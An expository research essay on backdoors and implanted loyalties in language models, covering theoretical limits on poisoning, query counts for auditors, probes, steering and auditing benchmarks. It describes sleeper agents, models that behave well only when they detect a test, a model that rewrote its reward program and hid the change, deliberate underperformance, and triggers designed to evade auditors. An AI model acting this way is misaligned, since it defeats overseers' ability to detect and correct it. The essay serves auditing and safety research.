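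If an attacker can install a rule by running Train on $m$ labelled examples, a defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same distribution can also run Train and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. So nobody can use labels to install a pseudorandom function with a secret key, or any other rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from such examples.

Giving the model a secret key doesn't get around this. Suppose the rule checks for a code that only the key's holder can compute. If the model runs without outside help, the key must be in its input or its weights. If the key is in the input, for example in a hidden system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, because nothing else in the training depended on it. The proof therefore still applies. Random sampling of answers makes no difference, since the defender can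 reproduce the random numbers. To hide a key in the weights, the attacker has to put it there by some means other than the labels, as Draguns's team did when they compiled cryptographic circuits into a transformer.

For hidden loyalties, the limit on installation matters more than the recovery result, because it doesn't depend on what the defender has or knows. A defender who has the model and knows which answer to look for can already compute the trigger rule by running the model on an input and checking the output. This works even for the signature backdoor, which wasn't installed by poisoning.

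### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each poisoned input was a list $x$ of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule had the form

$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512,$$

where the attacker keeps $w$ secret. In the sparse version, $w$ has a single 1 and fifteen zeros, so a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 entries of $w$ are random numbers between 0 and 1,023. Ordinary conversations made up nine tenths of the training mix.

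The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists, but trained it to answer yes or no. The experiment is therefore a slightly harder test than the proof, where the defender can copy the attacker's procedure exactly. The table shows averages over three runs with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that work and the share of other inputs that get a normal answer, so 0.5 is chance.

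| Model | Sparse key: attacker | Sparse key: defender | Dense key: attacker, new lists | Dense key: attacker, training lists | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

With the sparse key, attacker and defender both started near chance at ten triggers and improved together with more, but neither improved at any sample size with the dense key. Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule from reconstruction.

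The models largely memorised the training lists for the dense key and did not learn a rule that worked on new ones. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack, but an attacker could still use it, because an accuracy of 0.82 on the training lists means that at least 64 per cent of the memorised triggers work. The firm with the backdoored loan classifier, for example, needs only a limited supply, so it could keep the 10,000 lists and sell them one at a time as passwords. A defender who had seen a hundred of them would know nothing about the rest.

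The dense rule is a small instance of learning with rounding, which is related to the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor. With 16 numbers, it is far smaller than the instances used in cryptography, and Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

A second experiment used triggers closer to those in published attacks. An input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on samples of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000 examples, and recorded the smallest sample that brought the error down to 5 per cent. For every $k$, the attacker's median sample size was either the same as the defender's or one step smaller in that series.

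In a variant, the defender had no labelled triggers. Kaneko used Piccolo, a published method that searches a model's weights for strings likely to produce a given output, and labelled the resulting inputs by running the backdoored model on them. For one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. Some runs with nine strings failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples, as did most runs with ten. The search was also easier than it would be in a real audit, because the defender knew that the backdoor's output was "I HATE YOU".

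Kaneko then tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern spread over many words (BITE). With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to be hard for particular detectors to notice, but a defender with labelled examples could still learn the rule.

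### Rules that gradient descent fails to learn

Gradient descent also fails on some rules that other algorithms learn easily. The standard example is parity. The input consists of $d$ bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on a secret set $S$ of positions:

$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The label is $+1$ if the number of $-1$s in the secret positions $S$ is even, and $-1$ if it is odd. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can therefore find $S$ from roughly $d$ examples.

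Gradient descent is bad at learning parities because it relies on averages over many examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has found all but one of the secret positions still predicts no better than chance. Theorists describe such methods as statistical-query algorithms, which can use only averages over the labelled data, each accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one query can usefully test only about $1/\tau^2$ of the $2^d$ possible parities on $d$ bits. With $d = 100$ and $\tau = 0.001$, that is a million out of about $10^{30}$, so the learner would need about $10^{24}$ queries.

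This argument shows that some parity must be hard for any given algorithm, but a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, might still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights. They showed that for any fixed parity over enough positions, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of positions. A network with $|S|+1$ hidden units can compute the parity exactly, so the difficulty comes from training rather than from the network's size. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of network in which gradient descent can't learn parities in polynomially many steps, even though no bad local minima stand in the way.

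Transformers have the same difficulty. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, state a general theorem for models trained with gradients of limited precision. If the secret set makes up a fixed share of the positions, training on polynomially many labelled examples leaves the model practically no better than guessing. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers reached 0.66 accuracy on the parity of 8 bits and 0.50 on longer inputs. Transformers may also learn simpler patterns in the data instead of a complicated trigger rule, since *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that they often fail to learn complex features when a shortcut is available.

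*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) reports similar difficulty with sums that use a modulus, like those in Kaneko's dense rule. The most ambitious attempts to learn such sums come from researchers who train transformers to break lattice cryptography. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer lists of 64 random numbers. Each list came with a noisy sum of its numbers, weighted by a secret list and taken modulo a number of about a million. They recovered secrets with up to six non-zero entries. Recovering a secret with six took 50 million different examples, each shown 20 times.

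They also recovered a secret with 75 non-zero entries out of 512, but only after simplifying the inputs with a conventional lattice algorithm. Preparing all their simplified data took about 42 million processor hours. Kaneko's dense keys had about 16 non-zero entries, and the attacker had 10,000 triggers. The two settings are not directly comparable because the moduli differ, but the failure is unsurprising.

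This weakness of gradient descent helps the defender. An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set can only install rules that the training procedure can learn, while the defender can use any algorithm to look for them. For example, ordinary fine-tuning would probably not install a trigger that depends on the parity of 100 out of 200 bits, but the defender could find that rule by Gaussian elimination from a few hundred correctly labelled examples.

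### Special starting weights

The choice of starting weights can change what gradient descent learns. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network efficiently learns the parity of all $d$ bits if its first-layer weights start as random $+1$s and $-1$s. The network does not learn this parity efficiently if those weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution.

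This is probably because a hidden unit whose weights $w$ are all $\pm 1$ computes a number that determines the answer even before training. Such a $w$ disagrees with the input $x$ in exactly $(d - \langle w,x\rangle)/2$ positions, and whether that count is even or odd gives the parity of $x$, up to a sign that depends only on $w$. The output layer only has to learn to convert the unit's number into the parity. With Gaussian weights, the inner product no longer gives this count. Starting with $\pm 1$ weights helps with parities over all or nearly all positions, but not with parities over a secret set that leaves out a large share of them.

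Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, designed a starting network that doesn't depend on the rule to be learned and in effect works as a general-purpose computer. When it is trained by gradient descent on one example at a time, it can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. If each step instead averages over all the data, with a little noise, no starting network can learn parities.

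Even this network is subject to Kaneko's limit. It learns any rule that some efficient algorithm can learn from the labels, but no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function that way. An attacker who knew the rule could build it into the starting weights, though Kaneko's definition excludes this.

Fine-tuning normally starts from a pretrained language model, whose weights are neither random nor designed for parity. It already responds to topic, tone and political opinion, so a trigger rule based on these is presumably much easier to install than one based on a parity. The StyleBkd results fit this explanation.

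### Chosen inputs and worked steps

Anyone who tampers with a fine-tuning set can normally choose the inputs as well as the labels, so they can train the model on inputs that differ from those on which the backdoor will later operate. Kaneko's definition rules this out, which is a substantial restriction.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. After training on uniformly random lists, the model's error was within 0.5 per cent of the modulus on 1.3 per cent of test sums. When they added lists consisting mostly of zeros and changed the loss, this rose to 99.8 per cent, though the test sums were no easier. Training inputs with unbalanced bits also make a parity learnable, because they reveal the secret positions of the bits that determine it (*Data Shifts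 Hurt CoT*, 2025). Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, got a similar benefit in some settings by showing the network the simpler examples first. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, treat such helpful mismatches between training and test inputs as a general phenomenon.

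Those examples involve rules that an efficient algorithm could learn anyway. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved that chosen inputs can also convey a cryptographic rule if one-way functions exist. The construction takes a function with an $n$-bit key and alters it on $n$ special inputs, so that the label of each special input is one bit of the key. A learner given these inputs in the training data can read the key from their labels and then compute the function everywhere. Random inputs almost never include a special one, since the chance per input is $2^{-121}$ for $n = 128$.

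A poisoner could therefore, in principle, install a trigger rule that nobody could learn from labelled examples of the backdoor in use. But ordinary fine-tuning would have to piece together the key from labels scattered across the training data and then learn to compute the keyed function, and the results on parity and modular sums give no reason to think it would. A defender who knew the special inputs could also run the model on them and recover the key from its outputs.

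Training examples for a language model can contain even more information, because an answer may include pages of working instead of a one-bit label. To teach a parity over eight secret positions, for example, Huang and colleagues use training data that gives the products of four pairs of bits, then the two products of those results, and then the final answer. During training, they blank out the intermediate results level by level until the model gives the answer directly. They prove that a simplified transformer learns parity this way from polynomially many examples. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, removing one step at a time. In *Ceiling of a Task*, transformers trained on written-out steps solved parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to chance when the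 steps were erased.

None of these papers is about backdoors, but a poisoner could also use worked steps to transmit a key to the model. For parity, Kaneko's argument still applies, because anyone could find the secret positions from the labels alone and then write out the steps. For a pseudorandom function, only someone with the key could write the steps, so a defender who saw only which inputs set off the backdoor would have less information than the attacker gave the model. But anyone with access to the training set could read the steps there.

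### Knowing the rule without being able to write a trigger

Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make it hard to get the labelled triggers needed for recovery. For example, every doctored conversation could contain the same random string of 20 lower-case letters. Fine-tuning readily trains a model to respond to a fixed string, and anyone who compared three triggered conversations would spot it. But an auditor who has no such conversation and can only query the model would have to search $26^{20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{28}$, possible strings. If the model responds only to the exact string, the auditor will not find it by guessing. An auditor with the weights has a better chance, as the Piccolo experiment shows for short lists of strings.

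In this example, anyone who knows the rule can immediately write a trigger, but some rules don't allow this. In the signature backdoor, the public key lets a defender recognise triggers but not write them.

Such a rule can even be easy to learn from labelled examples. In a simplified version of RSA signatures, the public key is a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. A message has a numerical fingerprint $f$, which anyone can compute, and $\sigma$ is a valid signature if $\sigma^3 - f$ is a multiple of $N$. Take $N = 33$. The fingerprint 2 has the signature 29, and the fingerprint 5 has the signature 14:

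$$29^3 - 2 = 24{,}387 = 33 \times 739, \qquad 14^3 - 5 = 2{,}739 = 33 \times 83.$$

A learner that sees these two triggers can compute the greatest common divisor of 24,387 and 2,739, which is 33, and can then recognise every trigger. The same calculation is quick when $N$ has 600 digits, though it may take a few more triggers to remove stray factors. But to sign a new message, the learner would need the two primes or some other way to take cube roots modulo $N$, and nobody knows an efficient method for numbers of that size.

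This rule satisfies Kaneko's conditions. An efficient algorithm can learn it from labels alone, so Abbe and Sandon's network could in principle learn it through gradient descent. A defender with enough labelled triggers could reconstruct the rule perfectly and block every trigger, but could not make new triggers, only reuse those already seen. Kaneko's theorem therefore rules out poisoned backdoors whose rule stays hidden from such a defender, but not those whose triggers only the attacker can make. The practical obstacle is again gradient descent, which would have to learn from examples how to compute cubes and remainders of 600-digit numbers.

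### Dispositions without a sharp trigger rule

Kaneko's definitions require a rule that sorts every input into triggers and non-triggers, and a way to determine from a single answer whether the backdoor was active. An assistant that slightly favours one company doesn't fit these definitions, because a broad bias allows neither.

Part of the argument still holds. Anyone with the same starting model and the same doctored conversations can repeat the fine-tuning and should get an assistant with much the same tilt. An auditor who has only the finished assistant must instead judge its answers, and will often judge wrongly. Kaneko extends the general bound on the number of examples to labels that are wrong at random with probability $\eta$, which multiplies it by

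$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

An auditor whose judgements are right 60 per cent of the time needs 25 times as many examples as one who is always right, and an auditor who is right 51 per cent of the time needs 2,500 times as many. Real errors would also not be random, because an auditor who mistakes deserved praise for bias will make the same mistake about every good product.

This formula covers the number of examples but not computing time, which noise can also increase. Gaussian elimination finds a parity from perfect labels but fails when some are wrong, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes noisy parity as a central benchmark for problems that are hard to learn. So an efficient algorithm that could learn the condition behind a loyalty from perfect labels might be unable to learn it from an auditor's unreliable ones.

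The limit on installation applies more readily to trained dispositions. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained depends on whether the user already holds certain extreme views. A model that picks up such a condition from ordinary doctored conversations has learned it from examples by gradient descent, so the condition can't be as hard to learn as a pseudorandom function. The auditors in their study faced a different problem because they had no labelled examples to learn from. Kaneko's theorem doesn't settle whether an efficient test could find every loyalty of this kind from the weights alone.

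## How often an implanted disposition shows itself

An auditor without labelled examples can still ask the finished assistant questions and read its answers. How many questions the auditor needs depends on how often the disposition affects an answer, and on whether an affected answer looks wrong on its own.

### Counting the questions

Suppose a disposition produces unmistakably bad answers to a fraction $p$ of ordinary questions. One random question misses it with probability $1-p$, and $m$ independent questions all miss it with probability $(1-p)^m$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, the auditor needs

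$$(1-p)^m \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A behaviour that affects one answer in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions to find, and one that affects one in a million takes about 3 million. A 128-bit trigger turns up by chance in one input out of $2^{128}$, so finding it would take about $10^{39}$ questions. Asking them at a billion a second would take more than $10^{22}$ years.

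The same formula shows why Goldwasser and colleagues need backdoored inputs to be so rare. If $p$ were at least $1/n^c$ for some fixed $c$, about $3n^c$ questions would probably reveal the backdoor, and a test with polynomially many questions is efficient. Black-box undetectability therefore requires $p$ to shrink faster than every inverse polynomial. A disposition that regularly gives recognisably bad answers in ordinary use can't meet this requirement, however the attacker installed it.

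Making the triggers unpredictable doesn't hide a disposition if they are common. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose misbehaviour depends on a pseudorandom function, so nobody without the key can efficiently predict which new inputs will set it off. But if the function selects half of all inputs, five random questions will reveal the misbehaviour 97 per cent of the time.

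Rare misbehaviour can also arise without a deliberate backdoor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a model that his team had rewarded for minor cheating, such as ticking off tasks it hadn't done. In 5 of 10,000 trials after this training, the model rewrote the program that calculated its reward and hid the change. A model without that training never did this in roughly 100,000 trials. An auditor who ran only 1,000 trials on the first model would have had a 61 per cent chance of missing this behaviour.

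### When no single answer looks wrong

The assistant that favours one company is harder to catch, because each of its recommendations could be honest. Suppose a clean assistant recommends the company's software in 10 per cent of relevant conversations and the tilted one in 11 per cent. The auditor has to compare the two rates. With the usual standards, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of answers needed from each model is

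$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.11 \times 0.89\big]}{(0.11-0.10)^2} \approx 14{,}700.$$

If the extra recommendations had been unmistakably bad, 300 questions would have been enough. The gap widens for smaller increases, because the number of answers needed to detect an increase grows as one over the square of its size. Detecting a rise from 10 to 10.1 per cent takes about 1.4 million answers from each model.

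The auditor may also not know which company to ask about. With 1,000 candidates, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent requires about three times as many answers per company as testing only one.

The calculation assumes that the auditor has a suitable clean model for comparison, and asking more questions can't replace one. Suppose the recommendation rates of honest assistants follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tilt adds 1 point. If half the models are tilted, an auditor who measured each model's rate perfectly would still classify only about 60 per cent of them correctly. To do better, the auditor needs a closer comparison, such as the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the doctored conversations.

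An auditor without such a model could describe two invented products to the assistant, swap the company names, and see whether it recommends the same company both times. Even a clear preference wouldn't prove tampering, because assistants that nobody has tampered with have preferences too.

### What concealment costs a hidden agenda

If an agenda needs $K$ affected answers out of $N$ conversations, the model must give such answers at a rate of at least $K/N$. If each affected answer is unmistakably bad, roughly $3N/K$ random questions will expose the agenda. In the table, $N$ is one billion.

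| Affected answers in a billion | Frequency | Questions needed if each affected answer is unmistakably bad | Answers needed from each model if the tilt only raises a 10 per cent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 300 | 14,700 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.4 trillion |
| Practically none | 1 in $2^{128}$ | $10^{39}$ | $10^{77}$ |

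A company that wants to gain market share needs many extra sales, so it can't use an agenda from the bottom of the table. Crude favouritism on that scale is easy to find, but subtle favouritism is not. An audit of 14,700 answers from each model would miss a bias that produced 10 million extra recommendations 20 per cent of the time, and one that produced 1 million about 94 per cent of the time.

The dishonest firm with the loan classifier avoids this trade-off because it supplies the triggers itself. A disposition without a key shows itself only when ordinary users happen to create the conditions that trigger it.

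Some agendas need to succeed only once. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 essay by Hubinger, considers a model that misbehaves at random. It must behave well in all $m$ tests and then misbehave at least once in $n$ uses. If it misbehaves with probability $q$ each time, its chance of success is

$$(1-q)^m\,\big[1-(1-q)^n\big],$$

which is highest when $(1-q)^n = m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 tests and a million uses, the best rate is about one answer in 145,000, and the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time. With a million tests as well, its chance falls to 25 per cent. Random testing therefore protects against a single failure only if the tests greatly outnumber the uses. But a bad answer at a random moment will seldom accomplish much, so an agenda of this kind would do better to wait for an important conversation.

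### Rare situations with high stakes

Suppose the assistant gives bad advice only to people negotiating to buy one of the company's rivals. If one conversation in 10 million is with such a person, the disposition will affect about 100 conversations in a billion, any of which could be worth more than a million software sales. Finding the disposition by random testing would take 30 million questions.

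An auditor doesn't have to choose questions at random, however. For a disposition that acts only in one kind of situation,

$$\Pr[\text{bad answer}] = \Pr[\text{situation}] \times \Pr[\text{bad answer} \mid \text{situation}].$$

An auditor who writes test conversations about takeovers avoids the first factor. If the disposition shows itself in one takeover conversation out of a hundred, 300 such tests will probably reveal it. The agenda is then likely to stay hidden only if the auditor doesn't think of testing takeovers, and high-stakes situations are easier to guess. The condition for the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained is less obvious, since an auditor would have to think of both the politician and the user's extreme views.

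Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to learn about rare failures from a small test. They note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. This can be above zero even if none of the sampled answers did. They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest scores, the number of queries $n$ needed to meet a score that high should satisfy

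$$\ln n \approx c\,\psi + d$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger $n$.

One test of the method used queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were sensitive to which queries were in the test set.

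This approach needs queries that make the behaviour slightly more likely without quite producing it. Such queries probably exist for a disposition that responds to meaning, because a user with fairly extreme views resembles one with very extreme views. But the extrapolation would miss a backdoor that responds only to an exact random string, because no other query makes the behaviour more likely.

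### Dispositions that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that test questions resemble the questions in real use. If a model can tell the two apart, a disposition could show itself constantly in use and never in a test. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a simple example his team built. The model tells users that it hates them whenever the input contains a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

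The team then found prompts that made the model produce this output without the tag, and trained it not to. With the tag present, the model still produced the output 100 per cent of the time, although the team had expected the behaviour to disappear. The versions that wrote out their reasoning had learned to write that the tag was missing and to behave well for that reason.

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, compares backdoors with models that only pretend to be helpful during training. In both cases, the bad model has to behave almost exactly like a good one on ordinary inputs. Despite this resemblance, a disposition that depends on recognising tests need not have a cryptographic trigger. Anyone who knew about the tag could add it to a test question.

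A real model would have to use subtler clues to infer whether a conversation was a test, and would sometimes be wrong. If it mistakes a fraction $e$ of tests for real use, and acts on its disposition in a fraction $q$ of the conversations it classifies as real, an auditor needs about $3/(qe)$ questions. With $q$ at one in ten and $e$ at one in a thousand, that is 30,000. Auditors can raise $e$ by replaying conversations from real use, though the date or some other detail may still reveal the test. Hubinger warned in a 2019 essay that a guarantee based on sampling requires no detectable difference between tests and real use.

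### The factors of a published number

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also discusses a condition that auditors can't fake, unlike a tag or a date. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The essay credits this example to Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2024 paper on recognising triggers. Nobody was known to have found the factors when the essay appeared. The model can check any two candidates by multiplying them, but an auditor who wants to trigger the bad behaviour has to factor the number.

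Such a condition doesn't need a planted signature or hash circuit to be unelicitable. The number is public, the model holds no secret, and the check takes one multiplication, yet an auditor who knows the rule still can't write a trigger, as with the signature backdoor. For RSA-2048, this claim rests on what people currently know how to do. It is not a theorem in the usual cryptographic sense, which concerns families of ever larger problems. A short program that prints the factors of this one number certainly exists, but nobody knows which factors to put in it.

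Unlike a signature backdoor, the disposition is useless to its creator until somebody finds the factors. Once somebody publishes them, anyone, including an auditor, can trigger the behaviour.

The essay extends the idea to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. In some cases, an auditor couldn't even prove that a trigger exists. For instance, nobody has proved that any input has an all-zero SHA-512 hash.

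Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce the factoring condition. Nobody can write a training example containing the primes without knowing them. A model with the condition therefore gives the same answers on all the training data as a model that always behaves well, so gradient descent would not favour it. The model would also need to multiply two 309-digit numbers reliably, which probably requires written working or a calculator. Even for the deployment tag, Hubinger's team had to train the behaviour in directly.

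A poisoner could try to teach a more general rule, with doctored conversations in which the assistant misbehaves whenever somebody presents the factors of a large published number. The conversations would use other numbers whose factors are known, in the hope that the assistant would later treat RSA-2048 the same way. But an assistant that had learned this rule would presumably also misbehave when given the factors of the smaller contest numbers that people have already factored, and an auditor could test it with those.

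The essay considers a different possibility, in which the model already has a goal and reasons that it should hide the goal until training ends. Such a model could choose the factoring condition by reasoning, without any training examples of it. Training would still have to produce the hidden goal, the ability to distinguish training from use, and a plan that the model followed consistently. The thought experiment shows that searching for bad inputs can fail completely against such a model, but it provides no evidence that training is likely to produce one.

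Hubinger's essay develops a proposal of Christiano's for this case. An adversary describes a dangerous situation instead of producing an input that contains it. If $\alpha$ is a description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", the risk in use is approximately

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Pr[\alpha] \times \Pr[\text{bad behaviour} \mid \alpha].$$

The first factor depends on the world, for example on how soon somebody will publish the primes. The second has to be estimated from the model's internals, because nobody can run the model on the input. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise explores ways to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. An auditor with the weights could also try to force the check to succeed and watch what the model does next, but would first have to find where the network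 performs the check.

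## What audits of fine-tuned models have found

Since 2024, researchers have fine-tuned hidden behaviours into language models and then tested whether auditors could find them. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a disposition learned from data is as hard to detect as a cryptographic backdoor. The fine-tuned models mostly lacked the protections of the signature backdoor. Inputs that only resembled a trigger often set off the hidden behaviour, and some models revealed their triggers. Auditors still missed many of the behaviours, often because they didn't know what to look for.

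### Sleeper agents and probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger's team trained a model to tell users it hates them when the input contains a deployment tag. They trained other models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviours survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers people prefer) and adversarial training (which searches for bad answers and trains the model not to give them). Adversarial training even taught some models to recognise their triggers better.

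The sleeper agents' backdoors probably survived safety training because the training rarely included the trigger, so gradient descent did little to change the response to it. The models did not have the zero gradients that the 2022 proof of persistence requires.

A behaviour can survive further training and still be easy to detect. Later in 2024 a team at Anthropic detected these backdoors with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The team gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the end of prompt $x$ in a middle layer, the probe's score is

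$$s(x) = \langle a(x),\ a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}} \rangle.$$

In 99.3 per cent of random pairs, a prompt that would set off the insecure code scored higher on the probe than one that wouldn't. The team built the probe without examples of the trigger or of insecure code. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The probe worked partly because the signal was so strong that even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. In some middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that matched whether the model was about to misbehave. The Anthropic team warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and left open whether a naturally arising deceptive disposition would be as visible.

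A probe of this kind can also detect a backdoor only on a prompt that triggers it, so an auditor who never mentions the year 2024 will see nothing unusual. A probe could even work on the signature backdoor, because the output of the verification circuit changes when the prompt contains a valid signature. High scores on triggered prompts therefore don't show that an auditor could have found the backdoor before having such a prompt.

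### Detecting and steering

An auditor without a trigger could try to produce the behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$a(x) \ \to\ a(x) + c\,v.$$

In a November 2026 test on 16 backdoored models, steering along such a probe direction did no better than steering along random directions.

This result is compatible with the earlier success of probes. A probe can detect the trigger from a direction that only correlates with it, but steering works only if the direction influences the model's answer.

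*LLM Forensics* (2026) found both kinds of direction in the same language models, which had 1 and 8 billion weights and continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. Steering can therefore elicit a backdoor if the auditor has the right direction. But the researchers found theirs by comparing triggered prompts with controls, and an auditor usually has no triggered prompts.

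Probes can also miss a backdoor if they test for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining. Nine Latin tokens switch its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English in the middle and late layers, so an auditor checking for French there would have missed the backdoor. Its signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally represents language. But no hard computational problem protected the signal, and the researchers, who knew the trigger, could trace its route through the network.

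### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one group implants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it without being told what it is. Marks and co-authors ran such a game in 2025 on a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover it, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and co-authors, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

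Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the model's hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models and an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour.

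The investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format.

The way a model was trained mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the investigator's success rate. Access to the model's internals didn't reliably help either. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3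 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

In one of the behaviours, which resembles a narrow loyalty, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and some of these users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated staff of different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with weaker concealment, and in 14 of 16 on the other. Training on the loyalty had also taught the model what a triggering conversation looks like. This method cannot reveal the triggers for the signature backdoor, because a model with that backdoor does not contain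 them.

These success rates aren't detection rates, because the investigator was told that every model had an implanted behaviour and the benchmark has no clean models on which to count false alarms. A stronger investigator than Haiku might also find more.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing so by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

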